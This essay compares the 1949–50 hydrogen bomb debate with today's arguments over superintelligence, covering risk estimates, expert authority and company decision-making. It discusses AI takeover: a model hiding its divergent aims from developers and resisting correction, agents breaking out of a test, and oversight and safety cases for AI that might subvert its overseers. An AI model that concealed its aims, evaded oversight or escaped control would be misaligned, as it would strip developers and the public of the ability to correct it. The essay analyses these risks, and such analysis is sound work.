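After Truman's announcement, some opponents turned to limiting the weapon's use. In February 1950 Bethe and eleven other physicists asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. Bethe (1950) wrote in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that "we would lose far more than our lives" in a war fought with it, and condemned even threatening to use it.

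### Harm that nobody chooses

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls this the risk of AI takeover. A well-meaning developer could cause it as easily as a ruthless one, because developers train a model on examples and reward the behaviour they like rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The model may end up pursuing something a little different from what they wanted. Developers can notice this in a weak system and retrain it, but a system that surpassed them at planning and persuasion might hide the difference or prevent them from correcting it.

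If the danger lies in making the system, owning it gives no protection. The threat of reprisal that the majority relied on in 1949 works on leaders who value their cities, but nobody knows what would deter a system with aims of its own. Some people hope that a superintelligence under control could defend its owners against one that had escaped. It might, but the owners would first have to learn how to control theirs.

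An American AI that escaped control would endanger Americans at least as soon as anyone else, whereas the American hydrogen bomb threatened Russians. A government that believed its own AI posed this danger would have a reason to hold back that neither Truman nor Stalin had.

Superintelligence also leaves less room for a middle course than the hydrogen bomb did. A government could build hydrogen bombs, promise not to use them first, and keep the promise by doing nothing. The nearest equivalent for AI is to train a system and keep it isolated, which works only if the isolation holds. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the company's pursuit of success on a hacking test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway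 and hoping one of them doesn't crash. He blames negligent people and does not treat the agents' behaviour as a sign that superintelligence is coming.

All this strengthens the case for restraint, but it makes the hydrogen bomb a poorer analogy. In 1949 both sides agreed about what a Super would do to a city, but disagreed about whether having one would make the country safer. Bethe calculated that the blast from a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima would destroy almost every building within ten miles, and that the flash could kill people twenty miles away. With AI the harm itself is in dispute, and experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* suggests that damage from AI is more likely to resemble a nuclear winter, with uncertain effects spreading from one system to another, than the sudden destruction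 of a nuclear attack.

Fermi and Rabi could also condemn the Super "in any light" partly because it had no known civilian use, though McMahon objected that research had always helped people harness nature. Superintelligence might bring enormous benefits, so someone can consistently think it too dangerous to build without thinking it evil.

The annexes remain a close precedent for the part of the AI debate that concerns harms from using superintelligence. Forethought's list of dangers also includes a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new weapons that it might help them make. Better methods of controlling it would not remove these dangers, and would give those people a more reliable tool.

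### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

An episode from the wartime bomb project resembles loss of control more closely than the 1949 debate does. In the summer of 1942 Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth, and wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water and spread around the world. A single test could cause this disaster without an enemy or a decision to attack, and the people running the test would die with everyone else. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance, as Ord recounts.

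The physicists answered by comparing two rates. Nitrogen nuclei in very hot air release energy when they fuse, while electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it, so what matters at each temperature is the ratio

S = energy lost / energy gained.

If S is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they chose the assumption most favourable to ignition. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they meet. The true value of S therefore had to be higher than the one they calculated.

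Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion of a 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues, who found that energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrowest, at a factor of about 1.6, around 100 billion degrees, a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in enough air. Even there, collisions between electrons and light would carry away more energy and stop the reaction. The same process cooled the deuterium in the classical Super, the first hydrogen bomb design, and kept it from working.

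Bethe gave a simpler argument in his 1950 article. Stars keep burning because they are so large that radiation takes thousands of years to get out. Even Jupiter is too small to keep burning this way, so the Earth certainly is.

Ord thinks the scientists deserve credit for taking the question seriously but doubts that they checked their answer well enough. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking the answer wanted the bomb. He thinks a second team should have worked on the problem independently and a "red team" should have argued for stopping. He points to the 1954 Bravo test, which released three times the energy its designers expected because they had assumed that the isotope lithium-7 would contribute nothing.

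An error of that size would exceed a margin of 1.6. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the physicists studying ignition deliberately overstated the danger. Even so, Teller and his colleagues ended their report by recommending further work, because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

In the usual version of this story, Compton approved the first test because the chance of ignition was slightly below three in a million. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students give a figure ten times higher in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) and call the story apocryphal. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability.

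Both attitudes make sense if the uncertainty was about the calculation. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that it contained a serious mistake, and that if it did, the chance of ignition was 1 in 1,000. The total risk was then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but when a calculation rules out an outcome, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

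### Why AI has no equivalent calculation

Tegmark and his students want developers to try something similar for AI. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark's calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The estimate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* comes from a model in which trusted systems supervise more capable ones, which supervise others more capable still. The paper says this approach needs testing in more realistic settings before it can give a good estimate of the risk.

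Even a much better estimate of the risk from superintelligence would be a different kind of result from the calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The physicists knew the forces between nuclei and could calculate a limit on the reaction. Nobody knows a law that limits what a superintelligence could do, or a quantity that guarantees control as long as it stays above 1. Pessimistic assumptions are also less useful for AI. The physicists assumed the worst about nitrogen and still found a margin of safety, but someone who assumes that an AI can outwit every precaution has already assumed that it will escape.

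The closest thing to such a calculation is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers have proposed one for AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that nobody has demonstrated a safety case for powerful AI that might be misaligned (having aims its makers did not intend). It also finds no documented example of a leading laboratory's production use of scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

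Supporters of restraint can fairly ask developers to meet Compton's standard and not proceed until they have an answer. Opponents can reply that people have adopted many useful technologies without a proof of safety, and that the lack of one does not show that AI is dangerous. This reply is strong for systems whose failures people can survive and correct, but much weaker if people might not survive the first serious failure, as the wartime physicists thought possible.

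### Whether history proved Truman right

Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war in the 74 years since the Mike test. Critics of restraint can therefore say that the advisers warned of genocide, both superpowers built the weapon anyway, and the genocide never came. If such a famous warning was too gloomy, they can argue, today's warnings about superintelligence may be too.

Supporters of the advisers answer by citing the harm and near-disasters that did occur. Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died later that year. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.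 In the majority annex, the advisers had worried about the explosion of "a few" Supers, but by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) puts the current number of hydrogen bombs above 10,000.

The fallout is the best of these answers, because it was actual harm from making the weapon, though on a far smaller scale than the advisers feared. The near-misses are harder to interpret, because someone can take the switch in North Carolina as proof either that the danger was great or that the safeguards worked. The size of the arsenals shows how bad a war would have been but is little evidence of how likely one was.

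The absence of war in those 74 years also does not prove that Truman's decision was right, because it has several possible explanations. Hydrogen bombs may have deterred an attack that fission bombs would not have, which would support his decision. But fission bombs may have been enough, as *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* implies when it concludes that the United States could safely have risked holding back. Klyman and Piliero credit dialogue between the superpowers, and luck may also have played a part.

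Truman justified work on the hydrogen bomb by the United States' need to defend itself, and no nuclear power has attacked the country. But his condition for stopping was a satisfactory plan for international control, and there is still no such plan.

### What 74 quiet years can show

If the chance of a war with hydrogen bombs is p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 74 years without such a war is (1 − p)^74.

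| Annual chance of war | Chance of 74 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 48 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 10 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 99 per cent |

An annual risk of 5 per cent would have made such a long peace very surprising, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. It is poor evidence against a risk of 1 per cent, under which the peace was almost as likely as not. But at 1 per cent a year, a war in the next century is more likely than not. The record therefore cannot show that the risk is low enough to make the advisers' fears baseless.

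A record of survival is even weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone. Imagine 1,000 worlds like this one, each with a 5 per cent annual chance of a war that leaves no survivors. After 74 years, about 22 would still have inhabitants. If the annual chance were 0.1 per cent, about 929 would. At either level of risk, people in every inhabited world would look back on 74 years without such a war.

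Some philosophers conclude that survivors can learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from having survived. Others reply that people are more likely to exist if the risk is low, so their existence is some evidence of safety. The problem matters less for nuclear war in general, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors, but it applies fully to the ignition of the atmosphere, which would have left none. Confidence in the physicists' conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite therefore has to rest mainly on the physics.

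Another difficulty in applying the analogy to superintelligence is that the decades in which no hydrogen bomb was used in war are evidence about people. Leaders who wanted to live and expected retaliation did not order the use of a weapon that would do nothing without an order. A superintelligence would act on its own aims, which cannot be inferred from how human leaders treated their bombs. The good behaviour of today's models is more relevant, but those models may lack the ability to escape, so their behaviour is limited evidence about a system that could. Supporters of restraint face the same limit, because a near-miss with a bomber does not show that an AI would try to escape.

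A system that acts by itself would also have many more chances to fail than a weapon awaiting an order. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that if each test of control carries some risk of failure, the chance of staying in control falls exponentially over time. At a 1 per cent risk per test, the chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Tegmark and his students therefore want to know both how often such risks would arise and how large each would be, and they think wise policy could make them much rarer.

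Anyone who compares superintelligence with the hydrogen bomb should say whether the harm could happen without anyone deciding to cause it. Those who argue for building superintelligence fail this test if their evidence of safety is that governments never used their hydrogen bombs. Those who argue for restraint fail it if they apply the advisers' condemnation of deliberate slaughter to an accident without giving separate reasons to expect one.

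## Who decides, and what weight expert advice carries

A pledge not to build or use a weapon must come from someone with the authority to make it. In January 1950 that was President Truman, who ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the government's own panel of scientists. Other distinguished scientists supported his decision, and the people who warn about superintelligence today have a different standing from the advisers of 1949. Both facts weaken the conclusion supporters of restraint often draw, that governments should listen to the experts this time.

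### The committee's standing

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters. According to Galison and Bernstein, seven of the eight members who met in October 1949 had served since December 1946. The government had therefore chosen those seven almost three years before anyone asked them about a crash programme, and not for their views on it.

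They had no money at stake either. Six worked at universities or research institutes. Of the other two, Hartley Rowe was an executive of the United Fruit Company, and Oliver Buckley directed Bell Laboratories, part of the telephone company AT&T. Two days after the committee reported, another AT&T subsidiary took over running the Sandia weapons laboratory, for no profit. That connection was unlikely to bias Buckley towards stopping weapons work, yet he signed the majority annex.

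All eight advisers opposed a crash programme, and they repeated their advice when they met again in early December. The value of their agreement depends on how independently they reached it. If each adviser is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand, then the odds that eight who judge separately and all agree are right are (0.6/0.4)^8, or about 26 to 1. If seven of them simply follow the eighth, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. The committee was somewhere between these two cases. Lilienthal believed that without Conant's opposition the committee might well have favoured the Super.

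### What the members were expert in

The committee's report and annexes combine several kinds of judgement, and the members' training helped with some more than others.

| Claim | Kind of question | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| A concerted effort would probably produce the weapon within five years | Technical | Correct |
| The weapon's power would have no inherent limit | Technical | Correct in principle, with the 1951 design |
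| It was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade | Intelligence | They tested one in six years |
| Fission bombs would be enough for a reprisal | Military | York largely agreed, but no war tested it |
| Owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States | Political | Hard to separate from everything else that affected opinion |
| Nobody should ever produce it | Moral | No later event could settle it |

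The members of the General Advisory Committee did best on the technical questions, but these did not decide the matter. Strauss, like them, thought the weapon would probably work, but he wanted to build it. In its report, the committee acknowledged the military's "statutory and appropriate role" in settling how much fissionable material the country should produce. It deferred less on the Super, partly because the Commission had asked it whether the country would use one and what it would be worth.

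An exchange between two commissioners illustrates the limits of technical knowledge. Strauss asked Henry Smyth, a physicist, in writing whether the Soviets could probably build a Super and whether they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. When Strauss asked whether the United States could do without one, Smyth wrote, "I don't know."

### The scientists who wanted the bomb

Prominent scientists supported building the hydrogen bomb, so Truman could go ahead without rejecting science. Teller and Lawrence had the support of the mathematician John von Neumann and of Harold Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering deuterium. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's wartime superior, also supported the bomb. His brother Karl, a physicist who chaired the Defense Department's research board, wrote to Truman that it was foolish to forgo the bomb without inspection. Galison and Bernstein say that most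 of the physicists at Los Alamos supported it too.

Except for Teller, the same experts also gave different advice in different years. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, but in late 1945 they and Lawrence opposed it. By 1947 Fermi was urging the work again. In 1949 Lawrence campaigned for the weapon, while Fermi called it evil. A president who had asked these three men at another time could have received the opposite answer, although the basic physics had hardly changed.

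Teller gave the best-known statement of the view that scientists have no special authority over whether to build the bomb. In early 1950 he wrote that a scientist's job was to find out how the laws of nature work, and that it was "not the scientist's job to determine whether a hydrogen bomb should be constructed". He said that responsibility belonged to the American people and their representatives. Truman reacted similarly to a television discussion among Einstein, Bethe, Oppenheimer and others, telling Lilienthal that the country needed such intellects but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

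Teller's principle is right about who should decide. Expertise in thermonuclear physics does not qualify anyone to choose how much danger a country should accept. But the advisers were answering a government agency's questions, not trying to take the decision away from Truman, who remained free to reject their answers. The principle also applies to the scientists who wanted the bomb. Teller himself had spent the autumn lobbying for it, so he can hardly have meant that scientists should keep their opinions to themselves.

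### A secret debate

The Atomic Energy Commission had left the decision to Truman, but he heard the committee's case only secondhand. Oppenheimer had planned to appeal to Truman directly but gave up after failing to convince Acheson. Support for the committee's view also weakened inside the Commission. By 27 January Smyth was hinting that he might now accept the weapon, and Sumner Pike said he did not know what his own views were.

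The public heard almost nothing from the officials and scientists who knew most about the Super. After a senator mentioned it on television, the Washington Post ran a front-page story on 18 November 1949. Truman then forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it, although all five commissioners, including Strauss, had asked him to allow a public discussion. On the day of his announcement, he told Lilienthal to release nothing more without his approval. Lilienthal told the committee that they were "all gagged" and found the meeting "like a funeral party".

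Both supporters and opponents of the bomb called for openness. Arthur Compton, who favoured building it, wanted a full public debate. Bethe opposed the weapon but feared that a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race. The physicist Leo Szilard, another opponent, thought the public could not judge the question properly until the government had made the Soviets a generous peace offer. After the decision, some opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat, though the polls suggest a public debate would not have changed the outcome.

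### What opposition cost Oppenheimer

Opponents still had some influence after Truman's order, because Los Alamos needed theoretical physicists and many of them refused to come. Bethe told Bradbury in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong and that he would stay out of it. Bradbury complained that men like Oppenheimer and Bethe, whom younger physicists followed, lacked enthusiasm. He thought anyone who accepted a seat on the General Advisory Committee had a duty not to be neutral about the Commission's programmes. After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Bethe reluctantly agreed to help, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

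This lack of enthusiasm later became evidence against Oppenheimer. In December 1953 the Commission, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended his security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past links with communists. At a hearing in spring 1954, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him about the majority annex. Time reports that he also had trouble with the question of whether his committee had been unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, who missed the October meeting, had written to him beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refuse to make it.

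The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The board's majority had called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, whereas the Commission's majority said that it relied on his character and associations and that he had been entitled to his opinion. His unwelcome advice helped bring the case against him, but it does not fully explain why he lost his clearance. When his secretary read the committee's report in October 1949, she predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble.

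The case weakens the argument that governments can rely on official experts to warn them. An adviser has a reason to say less if he or she knows that a later government may treat an opinion as a sign of disloyalty.

### Today's warnings

The warnings about superintelligence come mostly from individuals and open letters rather than an official panel. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years and thought neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent within a decade but considered current models low-risk, according to Hiscott and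 Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, Digital Market Reports reported that month. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

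Bengio's advice conflicts with a belief that keeps many of those people at their companies, which Fortune (2026) describes as the theory that no rival will be as responsible, so the company should build the technology first. The history of the hydrogen bomb offers a little evidence for both positions. Physicists who stayed away in early 1950 made recruiting harder, as Bengio might hope, but their refusal did not outlast the Korean crisis. Some members of the General Advisory Committee asked Lilienthal whether they should resign, and he persuaded them to stay. A year and a half later, they supported rapid work on the new design.

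Public attention is a poor measure of how strong a warning is. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew only 6.1 million, though Fortune (2026) later described the two as nearly identical. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, reached about one million. Fortune suggests that the political climate had changed more than the argument.

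### Whether to believe people with shares

Unlike the advisers of 1949, many of the people now giving warnings have worked for companies whose value depends on the technology. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. The reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened.

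The critics' theory fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before he would have received any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His leaving early is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. When a warning comes from someone who still works at a company, it helps to look at what they are asking for. A licensing system that only large companies can afford might make their shares more valuable, whereas a halt to their own most advanced work probably would not.

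Insiders also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release. The advisers in 1949 likewise had access to secret designs, but their knowledge concerned a device, and most of it eventually became public. When an insider estimates the chance of extinction, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the estimate is based on unreleased models and how much on public arguments.

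A long list of signatures also doesn't show how many people would have refused to sign, because signatories choose themselves by agreeing with the statement. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, critics led by the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing it of taking severe risks. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. By contrast, the government appointed the General Advisory Committee before the question of the hydrogen bomb arose, so its vote could have gone either way.

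Experts also organise for other causes. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes two open letters from the summer of 2026, one in favour of controlling the pace of AI and one on the importance of open-weight models, which are hard to recall once downloaded. A government would struggle to satisfy both demands, though they are not strictly contradictory.

Disagreement among experts does not make it safe to ignore the worried ones. If one group puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, a government that trusted them equally would estimate about 5 per cent. If it trusted the sceptics nine times as much, its estimate would still be about 1 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10). Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. These numbers are invented, and even with a correct estimate, a government would still have to decide what benefits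 could justify the risk.

### Public opinion then and now

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In early 1950, by contrast, most Americans approved of Truman's announcement, though many wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first.

In 1950, following the government's official scientists would probably have led to a different decision about the bomb itself than following the public. Today, either approach could support slower AI development, which makes restraint easier to defend in a democracy than it was for Oppenheimer's committee. But people who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily support a ban. They may want only better testing or fewer data centres.

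### Decisions that moved to companies

In 1950 no company could have decided on its own to build a hydrogen bomb, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors decide what to train and, in most cases, when to release it. Gibbons compares this to the president's sole authority over nuclear launches, and notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Unlike the harm from a launch, the harm from a released AI model comes later and through other people, who might use it to attack computers or develop biological weapons.

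Her comparison leaves out an important difference in accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funding, as it could have done with the Super. A company head answers to a board and investors, and to the government only so far as the law requires. Coxon's followers, however numerous, do not gain a vote on the company's decisions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, changes less than its name suggests. Like the dialogue with China, it concerns AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), committing to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead,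 project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary, though CBS News quotes a description of them as morally binding (2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

The accord now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could give boards and officials better information than they have now. But the companies hire them, and a voluntary accord gives nobody the power to forbid a training run. The companies still decide whether to build superintelligence, unless the government uses other powers to take that decision from them.

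### "Whom to entrust"

Torenberg thinks the government should have the final say, but he does not argue for restraint. Writing in March 2026, when Anthropic was resisting some military uses of its models, he asks readers to imagine that a private company had built the atomic bomb in 1945 and would sell it to Truman only on conditions, such as a switch that disabled the weapon near cities. Torenberg argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's head believes, the company is now in that position. He says the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons, but only whom to entrust" with using them. He thinks critics of the government have to explain why someone else deserves that power, and that "America is all we have" until they do.

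Andreessen Horowitz, which published the essay, has a financial interest in the answer. It has invested in Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI, and in the weapons maker Anduril. All three could gain if the government bought AI from companies that set fewer conditions. A notice under the essay attributes the views to the writer rather than the firm. The firm's interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

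Torenberg is persuasive about using a weapon that already exists, since few people would want a company to hold a bomb and set terms for the president. But his example begins after the bomb has been tested. In October 1949 nobody had a Super, so whether to build one was still an open question, as it is now for superintelligence. He also grants that it is reasonable to wish nobody had invented superhuman AI. If the state has the authority to override a company that refuses to supply a dangerous technology, it has at least as good a claim to stop a company from creating one.

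### Why people build what they fear

A common reply to warnings from inside AI companies is that people who really expected a disaster would stop work. Tallarita looked for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. One is that people may keep working on something they fear because they think it is inevitable. The British physicist James Chadwick realised in 1941 that some country would build the bomb. The thought kept him awake, so he started taking sleeping pills, and he said in 1969 that he had taken them every night since. Though his fear was plainly sincere, he became head of the British team in the Manhattan Project in 1943.

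Tallarita also cites fear of an enemy and the prestige that states attach to the bomb. Another of his explanations is that people can accept a danger in theory without letting it affect how they live. He has himself worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing any important choice. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes a simpler motive in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023). He met a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 50 per cent and explained that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car".

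Because people can have these motives, their jobs do not show that they disbelieve their own warnings. The motives also give some support to Tallarita's prediction that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. But he bases the prediction on a project that succeeded, and two of the builders he names, Oppenheimer and Fermi, later advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Their advice did not stop the programme, and both eventually contributed to it. It still shows that people who have built one dangerous thing can object to a worse one, if someone with the power to refuse it asks them in time.

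Anyone who appeals to experts should specify which part of the decision the experts understand better than other people, and who would decide the rest. An argument for restraint fails if it treats a list of eminent signatories as settling how much risk a country should accept. If people who favor building say that scientists should leave the choice to elected leaders, their argument fails when they then leave it to unelected company heads.
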